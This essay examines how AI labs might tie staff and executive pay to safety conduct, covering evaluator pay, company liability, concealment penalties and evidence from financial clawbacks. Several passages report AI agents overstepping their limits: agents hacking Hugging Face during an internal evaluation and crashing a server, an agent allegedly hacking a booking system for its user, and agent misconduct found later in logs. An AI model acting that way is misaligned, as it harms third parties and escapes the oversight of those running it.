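Adam Scholl's LessWrong proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash appeals to opponents of penalties because it reduces the financial cost of honesty without threatening anyone. An evaluator with $3 million in ordinary equity loses $60,000 if her warning lowers the lab's value by 2%.

One objection to the proposal is that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it has something to lose. Another is that colleagues may accept an unwelcome decision more readily from an ordinary employee than from someone the lab pays separately, whom they may come to see as loyal to a rival "AI safety" camp. This seems a real risk in a small company, though the lab can reduce it by requiring flaws to be fixed whether or not people like the evaluator.

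Deciding who should receive cash is harder. The evaluator may write the report, but an executive with far more stock can overrule it, and researchers outside the evaluation team may know the model best. A lab would have to define who assesses the risk and who decides on the release, which it should probably do anyway.

Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Replacing fifty evaluators' stock pay with cash would cost about $75 million a year at OpenAI's 2025 average. But an early employee who moved to the evaluation team would also have to sell the shares she already owned, or she would keep most of her conflict of interest.

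A bolder suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then give them a huge prize. One reply pointed out that this would shut out anyone without another income. People who work for free may also be getting rewards from somewhere else, and a prize for correct warnings would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

### Making the company pay

Another alternative is to hold the company liable for the harm its models cause. The lab would then have a financial reason to test carefully, and an engineer could report her mistake without risking her own stock. This idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, names Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and the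 former antitrust official Lina Khan among the idea's supporters. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for those who make and use advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Supporters disagree about which liability standard to use. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development with keeping a pet tiger, whose owner owes compensation if it bites off a neighbour's hand, despite having taken reasonable precautions. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) also argues for strict liability, on the grounds that developers can't fully remove the risk advanced AI creates for digital infrastructure.

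In October 2026, even sympathetic writers saw problems with making AI companies liable for harm. Courts usually find negligence only when a company could have foreseen the harm, and The Indian Express cites the law professor Ryan Calo's warning that this may be hard to show when a model behaves harmfully in a new way. Strict liability removes that requirement, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, cautions that it might not work. It could also hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses, because a lab that has to pay for a customer's misuse of its model may prefer to keep the model and do the customer's job itself.

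Victims would also need to know whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an agent that allegedly hacked an Australian booking system to get its user into a full fitness class. Responsibility in such a case could fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent, or the user.

The company must also be able to pay. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that specialist insurers estimate the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer through which AI companies would risk their own money, enforce standards and review one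 another's incidents.

Liability should work best for harms that a lab can survive. If a release has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, a liable lab faces an expected cost of $1 billion. Liability deters much less when the damage would bankrupt the lab, as in the earlier $1 trillion example. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that liability depends on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible for an existential catastrophe, and calls for licensing and independent testing before release instead. *Product liability*, a New York Times editorial reprinted in DT Next, strongly supports lawsuits against AI companies but calls liability "an incomplete answer".

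Liability can also discourage reporting, which is a particular problem for anyone who chose it to protect reporting. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks noted that under the voluntary safety agreement AI companies signed in September 2026, an insurer could sometimes use an internally reported safety issue to deny executives cover against personal liability. An executive who might lose that cover has a reason to discourage written reports. So does a company worried about negligence claims, because a memo warning of a danger helps prove that the company knew about it. Strict liability should weaken the company's motive, since it owes compensation whether or not it knew.

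Holding a lab liable also doesn't determine how it treats its own staff. A company that has just paid $1 billion in damages may well look for an engineer to blame. Company liability doesn't protect employees who report problems unless the lab also promises not to pass the cost on to them.

### Punishing concealment alone

Supporters of penalties can reply that a lab could excuse honest mistakes that people report promptly and cancel stock only when they knowingly hide one. The engineer with the wrong test setup would lose nothing by coming forward and could lose $200,000 by keeping quiet, so the penalty would encourage the reports that opponents want. This answers much of the opponents' objection, but only if the lab can meet several demands.

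For a fine on hiding errors to work, the lab has to find enough of the hidden errors. Suppose the fine is $200,000, and embarrassment and harm to her career make reporting an error cost an engineer $30,000. If the lab has a 25% chance of catching her, staying quiet costs her $50,000 on average, so she reports. At 10%, staying quiet costs her $20,000 on average, so she doesn't report unless the lab raises the fine above $300,000.

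The lab must also prove that the engineer knew about her mistake. If she never noticed it, she hasn't concealed anything, and fining her would bring back the original problem. Suppose an audit finds the bad test 25% of the time, but the lab can prove she knew in only half of those cases. Her chance of a fine is then 12.5%, which makes the expected fine for staying silent $25,000, so she hides the error after all.

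Computer records should help with both. According to Kahn, Anthropic seems to have discovered some of its agents' misconduct only months later, when it searched old activity logs. Nobody has shown that an employee hid those incidents, but the same kind of search could expose an error that someone had hidden. The lab would need to defer enough stock to have some left to cancel when the error was found.

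Deliberate breaches need a penalty even when the engineer confesses. If the lab forgave them completely, an engineer could skip a test, collect a $400,000 bonus for meeting the deadline and then confess. With $3 million of stock at risk and a 20% chance of detection, as in the earlier example, silence would cost her $600,000 on average. The lab could charge $500,000 to those who confess. She would then gain nothing by breaking the rule and confessing, because the charge exceeds the bonus, but she would still have a reason to confess if she had already broken it, because silence would cost her more. A lab can therefore reduce the penalty for those who confess without losing deterrence, as long as it stays above the gain from the breach and below the expected cost of silence.

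Employees also have to believe the protection is real. A promise in a staff handbook may not persuade someone who has followed the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of researchers. The lab could write the protection into the stock agreement and have an outside body receive the reports, as American aviation does. Someone other than the employee's manager should decide whether a mistake was honest. A report may expose a colleague who made the same mistake, so the lab could give that colleague a few days to come forward on the same terms.

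Finally, a penalty for concealment doesn't make a lab act on the concerns it receives. OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about its security practices when testing models, according to New York Times reporting in The Indian Express. A concealment penalty would have changed nothing there, because those employees had already spoken up. It also wouldn't apply to an executive who read every warning and openly approved the release anyway.

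## The proposal to bind executives only

A middle position would put only executives' pay at risk, not researchers'. It would cover the people who decide when to train and release a model, perhaps a dozen at a lab with thousands of staff. Their contracts would list in advance the acts for which they would forfeit stock, and someone outside management would decide whether an executive had committed one.

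### Why executives and nobody else

An engineer who skips a safety test is often trying to meet a deadline set by an executive, who can move it and also decides how many people do the testing. Fining the executive might persuade him to give the engineer's whole team another two weeks, whereas a fine for the engineer might make one person more careful.

Executives also have more to lose, since their unvested grants can run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and they gain more from an early launch because they own more of the company.

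The case against penalties also supports binding only executives. An engineer who gave a model the wrong tools may be the only person who knows about the mistake, so the lab should not make her afraid to report it. An executive rarely runs tests himself and mostly hears about errors from other people, so threatening his stock should deter fewer first-hand reports.

Because the proposal covers only executives, an engineer who forges a test result would still face no penalty beyond dismissal. Supporters accept this drawback because they think executives make the most dangerous decisions.

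### Recovering pay after wrong accounts

American listed companies already have a pay penalty that applies only to executives. Under Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a listed company must recover some executive pay after it corrects a significant error in its accounts. Suppose a chief executive receives a $3 million bonus for meeting a revenue target, and the corrected accounts show he earned only $2 million. The company must recover the extra $1 million, even if he knew nothing about the error and has already paid tax on the money. The rule covers the previous three financial years, and the company can't insure him against the loss or pay him back.

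Independent directors can waive collection only in a few situations, such as when the legal costs would exceed the amount owed. This is the feature an AI lab would most want to copy, because it requires a board to recover pay even from a chief executive it likes. Companies have had to follow the rule only since December 2023, so there is little experience to learn from.

Anthropic came under the rule when it listed on Nasdaq, and the only reported trigger in its own recovery policy is the same as the rule's. A safety breach alone wouldn't meet that trigger, even if it led to a disaster that halved the share price, because the revenue from an untested model would be real and the accounts would be correct.

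The rule also covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, such as revenue or the share price. Stock that vests because an executive stays in the job isn't covered, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have to recover the Amodeis' RSUs even if it had to correct its accounts.

### Named responsibility in British banks

Britain makes senior bankers personally responsible for what happens in their area. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in his area, regulators can fine or ban him, but only if they show that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. He can appeal to an independent tribunal.

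The regime puts no fixed share of a senior manager's pay at risk. In 2016, separate rules required banks to spread senior managers' bonuses over up to seven years and keep the right to claw them back for at least seven. Regulators have since shortened the deferral period.

The case closest to an AI release involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many people couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for doing too little to check that a supplier was ready. An AI executive who approved a release after asking the testing team too few questions would be in a similar position. But a fine of that size would be too small to matter to the executive, and Abarca's came five years after the failure.

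### Bonuses at Microsoft and Boeing

In 2024 a federal review board found that Microsoft could have prevented a break-in by Chinese hackers, who had read American officials' emails. Microsoft responded by tying part of its senior leaders' pay to security. From July 2024, a third of the individual part of each leader's annual bonus depended on how the compensation committee of Microsoft's board judged their security work. This put only a small share of their pay at risk, because the individual part is only a portion of the bonus and most of their pay is in stock.

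The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The cut reduced his total pay by about 6%, but it still rose to $79.1 million.

Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024. It made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score at its commercial aircraft business, for non-union staff as well as executives. Before the accident, operational goals that included safety and quality determined a quarter of the score. The board's compensation committee decides what top executives receive.

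It is hard to tell whether either change helped. American regulators let Boeing build more 737s from October 2025, which suggests they trusted its factories more. But Boeing had also replaced its chief executive, and regulators had spent nearly two years watching it closely.

Managers can also game a bonus score, just as they can game an injury count, and executives can negotiate easy security milestones at the start of the year. A penalty for one specific act should be harder to game if the contract describes the act well.

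### One waived test

Suppose a lab requires an outside firm to spend two weeks testing each new model's hacking ability before release. A rival announces a launch for Tuesday. On the Friday before, the executive in charge of releases waives the test, and the model goes out on Monday and causes no harm.

His stock agreement could contain this trigger:

> An executive loses stock for approving a model's release before every test in Schedule A is complete, unless the safety committee agreed to an exception in writing beforehand.

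He would lose stock under this clause even though the model did no harm. The judge only needs to check the approval, the test record and any written exception.

The judge could be a panel of three people who don't work for the lab or own its stock. The agreement could cap the penalty at one year's equity grant, valued on the day of the grant. If the grant was worth $20 million, the executive might lose $5 million for a waiver he recorded openly and all $20 million for one he hid. For three years, the lab would hold back enough of his stock to cover the cap. He would have thirty days to appeal to an arbitrator, who could reduce or overturn the penalty but not increase it. The stock would stay frozen until the arbitrator decided.

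If he owns $300 million of the lab's stock and the early launch raises its value by 1%, he gains $3 million. An open waiver costs him $5 million, which is more than he gains. Hiding the waiver costs him $10 million on average if the panel has a 50% chance of finding out.

The clause as written would be easy to evade. The executive could remove the test from Schedule A just before the release, call the new model an update to an old one, accept a two-hour version of the two-week test, or ask his deputy to approve the release. The lab could also replace the pay he lost with a $20 million "retention grant" the following spring. The agreement would therefore have to define a new model and a complete test, make changes to the schedule take effect only after a few months, hold him responsible for his deputy's approvals, and ban replacement grants.

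The word "release" is also a problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so no executive had approved a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report tracking OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, describes the decisions that came before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, without running the monitors that read the models' reasoning.

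A clause covering internal tests would help only if a written rule had required those monitors. The British standard would work better here, because a judge could ask whether the executive in charge of internal testing had taken reasonable steps after the crash. But executives would be less sure of what could cost them money. A lab could use both standards, with a fixed penalty for breaking a listed rule and a separate hearing for serious failures that no rule covered.

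If the trigger refers to the lab's safety policy, small changes in the policy's wording can make the trigger useless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to working with outside parties on evaluations. According to Not For Private Gain, its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". An executive who refused all outside testing would violate the first provision but not the second.

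Broad wording is no safer. A lab could penalise "conduct that harms its mission", but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. A chief executive could use such a clause to penalise a head of safety for delaying a launch, arguing that the delay helped a less careful rival. The chief executive could also excuse waiving a test by arguing that the model might cure diseases.

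### Founders with billions

The $20 million cap would barely affect a founder. Gerut's estimate of $200 billion for Anthropic's seven co-founders averages nearly $29 billion each. If an early launch raised the company's value by 1%, a founder would gain about $290 million on paper. The risk of losing one of the Amodeis' $505 million grants from 2026 would outweigh that gain only if the penalty were more than 57% likely.

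Much of the founders' other stock has already vested, so malus no longer applies to it. Financial Express reports that about 5.1 million shares vested for each of the Amodeis in 2025 alone, worth about $420 million at the listing price.

Founders could volunteer to put some of their vested shares in escrow under the same clause. Five per cent would be worth about $1.4 billion per founder. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the lock-up on Anthropic's founders lasts up to a year, so they can't sell most of their shares yet anyway. They have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so much of any penalty would come out of money meant for charities. That could make the threat weaker or stronger, depending on how much the founders care about those charities.

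Taking away a founder's authority may work better than taking money. British regulators can ban bankers from senior jobs, and a lab's board could stop an executive from approving releases for a year. Someone who mainly wants to build the first superhuman AI would probably hate that suspension more than losing $500 million. The suspension would also work on Sam Altman, who had no OpenAI equity to lose as of February 2026.

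### Pressure on the people below

An executive with $20 million at risk has a strong reason to shift the blame to someone else. He might press an engineer to mark a test as complete and then say he relied on her. Relying on a supplier's assurances didn't protect Abarca in the TSB case, and a lab could similarly require executives to check the evidence before they approve a release. That should spare the engineer some of the blame, though she could still lose her job.

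The chief executive also has a new reason to dislike bad news, because a researcher who reports that the hacking test never took place could cost him $20 million. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. The case shows that a chief executive may go after a whistleblower even at a bank with rules to protect them, though Staley wasn't trying to avoid a pay penalty.

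So exempting researchers from penalties isn't enough to keep them willing to report. They would also need a way to reach the panel without going through their managers, and the agreement should treat an attempt to unmask or punish someone who reports as seriously as a hidden waiver.

### Who could judge the case

A company's own directors may be reluctant to punish its chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Boards at Transocean and Microsoft did cut the chief executive's bonus, but in both cases he had proposed the cut himself, and a penalty that depends on the offender proposing it won't deter many people.

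At OpenAI, the obvious candidate is the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. It can halt a model's release, and its only duty is to OpenAI's mission. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback.

The committee would still be a weak judge. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI hasn't published the scope of the committee's approval right over safety matters, so it's unclear whether that right covers cancelling an executive's stock. If the committee had approved the release in question, it would also be judging its own decision. It seems better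 suited to granting exceptions in advance, with a separate panel handling penalties.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more financial independence. Its five trustees can't own Anthropic shares, and Financial Express reports that they receive $400,000 a year in cash, with another $25,000 for the chair. Their pay can't depend on the company's profits or on anything it does. Anthropic paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Trustees' fees for that period come to only about $1.5 million, so the Trust could probably afford an investigator.

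The Trust has no power to punish anyone. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The Substack newsletter thezvi argues that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The last criticism matters less here, because checking whether an executive waived a listed test takes little knowledge of AI safety. The newest trustee, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist who should have no trouble reading a test record.

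The directors the Trust elects could impose a penalty, but they work alongside the people they would be judging. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that both Amodeis were on the board before the listing, when the chief executive could also break a tied vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, but one of its members, Vas Narasimhan, also chairs the committee that sets executives' pay.

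The Trust could instead appoint the three-person panel, and executives could agree in their stock contracts to accept its findings. The board would then have to cancel the stock, much as it must recover pay under Rule 10D-1. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could tell the panel directly if a test never happened.

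## Whether deferral and clawbacks have changed conduct in finance

No AI lab is publicly known to have tried a pay penalty for unsafe conduct, so the best evidence comes from listed companies and banks. Clawbacks seem to reduce the accounting errors that trigger them. It is less clear that they make executives more honest, because some apparently switch to tricks that clawbacks don't cover. The evidence on deferred bonuses at banks is much thinner, and some of the clearest results come from experiments with students.

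### Fewer corrected accounts

Hundreds of American companies adopted clawbacks for restated accounts between 2005 and 2009, long before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made them compulsory. Most of these applied only in cases of misconduct. Many other companies had no clawback, so researchers could compare the two groups.

*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared 343 companies that had a clawback by 2009 with 1,840 that didn't. It left out financial firms because those that took bailout money had to accept clawbacks. Before adopting a clawback, the 343 companies misstated their earnings and later had to correct them in 11.9% of years. Afterwards, they did so in 1.3% of years.

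Much of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The researchers matched 254 of the adopters with similar companies that never adopted a clawback, and assigned each match an imaginary adoption date. Restatements also fell steeply at the matched companies after those dates. The adopters' fall was about six percentage points larger, which is still a large effect and roughly half of their total fall in the matched comparison.

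Errors also took about 15 months on average to come out in this sample, so the latest accounts may have looked clean only because nobody had found the errors yet. The result held without 2009, the last year in the data.

deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, used a similar before-and-after comparison and also found fewer misstatements. Investors treated the companies' reported earnings as more informative after the change, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Both studies share a weakness, which is that the companies had chosen to have a clawback.

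### Why companies choose clawbacks

If a company's accounts are clean for three years after it adopts a clawback, the clawback may have had nothing to do with it. A board that adopts one after discovering overstated revenue might also have fired the finance chief and hired better accountants.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) report in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* that companies were more likely to adopt a clawback if they had restated their accounts before, were bigger, or had more independent boards. Researchers can match companies on these features, but not on a change missing from their data, such as a new finance chief who checks the accounts more carefully.

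Careful companies might also adopt clawbacks to advertise how careful they already are, but the 2012 data don't fit this explanation well. Before adoption, adopters were slightly more likely than other companies to misstate their earnings, although the difference was barely significant and disappeared in the matched comparison.

The finance scholar Diane Denis objected that researchers can count only the errors that somebody finds and the company admits, and an executive who would lose his bonus over a restatement has a reason not to admit one. Auditors may also have searched less carefully. After companies adopted clawbacks, their auditors charged less, finished sooner and reported serious weaknesses in the companies' internal controls in 2.2% of years, down from 9.5%. Chan and colleagues took this as a sign that the accounts had become safer, but less careful auditing would produce similar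 results.

Edmondson ran into the same problem on hospital wards, where a low error count could mean that nurses were careful or that they were afraid to report errors. The problem is serious for anyone using these studies to answer the case against penalties, because opponents of penalties also predict a fall in reported errors.

### Cutting research to hit a target

A chief executive who needs another $10 million of profit by December can, for example, assume that customers will pay bills they probably won't, which may lead to a restatement later. He can also cancel $10 million of research, which is legal but may be terrible for the company. If a clawback applies only to restated accounts, he can't lose pay under it for cancelling the research.

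Chan and colleagues (2015) looked for this switch in 236 matched pairs of companies with and without clawbacks. Among companies whose accounting choices raised reported profits, clawbacks were associated with a reduction in that boost of about 2% of assets. But spending on research, advertising and administration also fell below its expected level, by about 2.4% of assets. Cash flow was lower than expected too, which can happen when a company offers discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward.

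Total manipulation, counting both kinds, rose slightly. The rise was statistically weak, and weaker once the researchers accounted for how executives were paid, so the safest conclusion is that total manipulation didn't fall.

Nobody can observe this sort of manipulation directly, so the researchers estimated how much a similar company would normally spend and treated the gap between that estimate and actual spending as suspicious. A company that cancelled a useless project would look the same as one that cancelled a good project to raise its reported profits.

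Other results make the suspicious explanation more likely. The switch happened mainly at fast-growing companies and at those whose big investors trade in and out quickly, where missing a profit target hurts executives most. Companies that made the switch had higher profits and stock returns for a while, but the gains were gone after three years. Another study, described in CFO's *Will the SEC ever finalize section 954, the clawbacks rule*, found that managers also lowered their companies' tax rates once a clawback was in place. Paying less tax is another way to increase reported profit without risking a restatement.

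### More caution

Clawbacks may also make executives more cautious in general. Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, found that share prices became less volatile at companies with clawbacks, partly because those companies invested and borrowed more conservatively. The result held under three statistical methods, including one that matches similar companies and one designed to account for companies choosing their own clawbacks. These methods help, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be fully tested.

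On average, shareholders gained from the extra caution. The gains were larger at companies with fewer opportunities to grow, less research spending or a record of wrongdoing. AI labs have great opportunities to grow and spend heavily on research, so their shareholders might gain little or lose. But shareholders bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so caution that costs them money could still benefit everyone else.

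Zhang studied 228 financial firms from 2007 to 2012 in the thesis *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior* and found that firms took less risk after adopting clawbacks. Banks and brokers accounted for much of the change. The period runs from the start of the financial crisis into the recovery, when many banks would have become less risky even without clawbacks.

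### When clawbacks became compulsory

The SEC's 2022 rule forced clawbacks on companies that had not chosen them, which removes part of the selection problem. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger studied the rule's effects by comparing companies that had to adopt a clawback with companies that already had one, using data from 2019 to 2024.

*After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (Leeds School of Business, 2025) reports that companies newly affected by the SEC's clawback rule hired more accountants, paid their auditors more and published their earnings faster. Share prices rose by about 1 to 2% around the SEC's main announcements, so investors apparently valued the rule. The researchers had expected boards to protect executives by rearranging their pay, but found no sign of it.

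The higher audit fees make Denis's worry that auditors stop looking seem weaker here, because the early adopters had paid their auditors less. The fees also suggest how a penalty on executives could help at an AI lab. An executive who might lose stock over a bad safety test has a reason to hire more testers, which is probably more useful than fear of the penalty alone.

But hiring accountants doesn't guarantee correct accounts. Errors can take years to surface, and Schonberger said the rule's full effect on misreporting wouldn't be clear for some time. The comparison is also imperfect because the companies that already had clawbacks had adopted them voluntarily and may have differed in other ways.

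### Students and bankers

It is hard to tell from bank data whether deferral and malus have made bankers take less risk. A bank's profits show how its loans turned out, but not which banker would have made a riskier loan under a different bonus. *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, said that no empirical paper had clearly identified how Europe's limit on bonuses affected individual bankers' risk-taking.

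A study of six large British banks measured how deferral and the bonus cap affected bankers' pay, not their conduct. Bank Underground reports some evidence that deferral raised total pay. This is relevant to what deferral might cost an AI lab, but not to whether it would prevent harm.

*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment by Bank of England researchers in which participants made investment choices under different bonus schemes. A bonus that grew with gains but never shrank with losses encouraged participants to take risks. Those with a capped bonus or malus took less risk, although the difference narrowed significantly under some conditions.

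The cap may also have made people put less effort into finding good projects. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) warned in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* that this could make a bank riskier if bankers stopped screening projects carefully. A pay rule at a lab could cause a similar problem if it made researchers take less care over parts of their job that the rule didn't cover.

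The second experiment in *Does bonus cap curb risk taking?* (Harris, Tanaka and Soane, 2020) had 253 participants. Some received a bonus based on their own results, and others received one based on how they did compared with their peers. People took more risk when they were competing. Malus and the bonus cap reduced risk-taking when participants weren't competing, but had a significantly weaker effect when they were.

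This is a concern for anyone designing a penalty for an AI lab, because a lab's stock is worth more if it releases a strong model before its rivals do. An executive who thinks a month's delay will lose the market to a competitor may take the same risk even if malus applies.

In an experiment, participants took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss. A lab could copy this by cancelling part of everyone's bonus after a serious safety failure. But the experiment measured losses automatically, whereas a lab's team might be able to hide a failure, as GAO's experts feared would happen with group bonuses in factories.

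The journalist Huw Jones reported that the Bank's experiment used university students. The sums at stake were much smaller than a banker's bonus, and the students didn't have to wait five years to learn whether an investment had failed. The experiments are good evidence that malus can change a choice when people understand the penalty and expect it to apply, but they can't show how often a real employer would apply it.

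### How often companies take the money

Clawback policies are common, but companies rarely use them. The magazine Strategic Finance reports that 92% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a clawback policy in 2016, and that there had been little litigation over these policies. From 2004 to 2019, American companies restated their accounts 6,736 times, and about 500 of those restatements involved alleged misconduct. Only 15 restatements could be matched to a clawback started by the company itself.

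Some of those companies had no clawback policy, particularly in the early years, and some boards may have cut bonuses without announcing it. Even so, if all 15 involved alleged misconduct, they would make up only 3% of such cases.

The government was also slow to use its own powers. A 2002 law let the SEC recover bonuses from chief executives and finance chiefs after restatements caused by misconduct. The SEC waited until July 2009 to use it against someone it didn't accuse of any other violation, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto. By September 2011 it had brought similar cases involving nine more companies. Chan and colleagues count only five successes in total.

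The 2022 rule leaves boards less choice, but by late 2025 only a handful of companies had reported recovering pay under it. The department store Macy's recovered $600,000 in April 2025, after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs over three years. National Law Review reports that about 72% of the companies in its 2025 data on restatements didn't indicate whether they had checked if they needed to recover pay. The figure was 28% in the last quarter, so companies may be getting used to the rule.

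Clawbacks are probably rare because boards dislike suing people they know and the money often isn't worth the legal fees. It is less likely that the threat of a clawback deters almost all executive misconduct, given the 500 restatements with alleged misconduct.

Penalties can lose their deterrent effect if they are rarely imposed. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of detection stopped an engineer with $3 million of unvested stock from skipping a safety test for a $400,000 bonus. If the lab penalises only one in ten of the people it catches, her chance of losing the stock falls to 2% and her expected loss to $60,000. The lab would have to put more than $20 million of her stock at risk to deter her again.

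A person's belief about how likely a penalty is matters more than the true likelihood. A single famous case can make people think penalties are likely, and a record of quietly letting people off can make them think penalties are unlikely.

### Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs

The most famous case is Wells Fargo, whose staff opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't requested, often to meet sales targets. The bank fired about 5,300 employees over five years. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, forfeited more than $40 million in September 2016 (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Clawback provisions*, 2016). The board took another $28 million from him the following April, and the total for senior executives passed $180 million.

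These were large sums even for rich executives. But the Los Angeles Times had reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the board acted against Stumpf only after regulators fined the bank and senators attacked him in a televised hearing. An executive at another bank could reasonably conclude that he would lose his pay if a scandal became front-page news, but he would learn much less about what happens when a board discovers the same problem privately. Ilona Babenko, who studied 272 companies with clawbacks, concluded that how strict they are depends on the company enforcing them.

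Goldman Sachs took longer to penalize its executives. In 2012 and 2013 it helped 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, raise $6.5 billion, and people connected to the fund then stole much of the money. In October 2020, when Goldman settled with the authorities, its board announced $174 million of forfeitures, clawbacks and pay cuts for current and former executives. The chief executive, David Solomon, lost pay although nobody accused him of taking part in the scheme.

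Goldman's case supports long recovery periods. A penalty that expired after three years would have missed almost everyone, because most of the facts took longer than that to come out. The case also shows that a board can make senior people pay for failures below them, which is what supporters of applying penalties only to executives want. But Goldman announced the penalties on the day of a multibillion-dollar settlement, so its directors, like Wells Fargo's, were acting under heavy outside pressure.

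### A discount for companies that withhold pay

In March 2023 the US Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot programme to encourage companies to penalise people more often. The programme reduced a company's fine by one dollar for every dollar of pay the company withheld or recovered from employees involved in a crime, or from supervisors who had known about the misconduct or deliberately ignored it.

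Suppose a company owes a $50 million fine and withholds a $1 million bonus from a manager who paid bribes. It keeps the $1 million and its fine falls to $49 million, so it ends up $2 million better off. If it had already paid the bonus and tried in good faith but failed to recover it, the fine could still fall by up to $250,000.

According to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note*, three companies had received a discount halfway through the pilot: the chemicals company Albemarle, the software company SAP, and TD Bank. All three had withheld unpaid bonuses, and none had clawed back money already paid. Even so, SAP had to defend its decision in court. TD Bank was also allowed to delay paying part of its fine while it tried to withhold more pay.

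The discounts were small, about $763,000 for Albemarle and about $109,000 for SAP, compared with criminal penalties of around $100 million each. Both companies got far bigger reductions for cooperating and fixing their problems, 45% for Albemarle and 40% for SAP, and withholding the bonuses counted towards those too. Companies told the Department that recovering pay could cost more than it brought in, and that some countries' employment laws made recovery difficult even after an employee's conviction. That may be why all three companies withheld pay instead.

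The other half of the pilot applied to every company that settled with the Criminal Division. Sixteen companies had to make good conduct a factor in their pay systems, for example by refusing bonuses to employees who broke compliance rules. One company added following the rules and reporting misconduct to its annual review criteria and ran a campaign to publicize the change. It then received more internal reports of possible problems.

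This is one of the few pieces of evidence that linking pay to conduct can increase reporting, but it is very weak. The Department was praising its own programme, named neither the company nor the number of reports, and couldn't separate the effect of the change in reviews from that of the publicity campaign. The reviews also gave people credit for reporting, which even opponents of penalties might welcome.

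The pilot's three years ended in March 2026. That month the Department announced its first corporate enforcement policy to cover nearly all its criminal cases against companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says the new policy explicitly replaces earlier ones issued by individual parts of the Department. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) says the broadest version of that claim comes from the press release. The pay discount has therefore probably lapsed, unless the Department extended it separately.

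### From company accounts to safety tests

A financial restatement is an unusually convenient trigger for a clawback because the company publishes it, an outside auditor checks the corrected figures, and the board can calculate how much excess bonus an executive received. At an AI lab, a signature on a test that nobody ran would be almost as convenient, since the lab could confirm from its logs that the test didn't happen and identify who signed for it.

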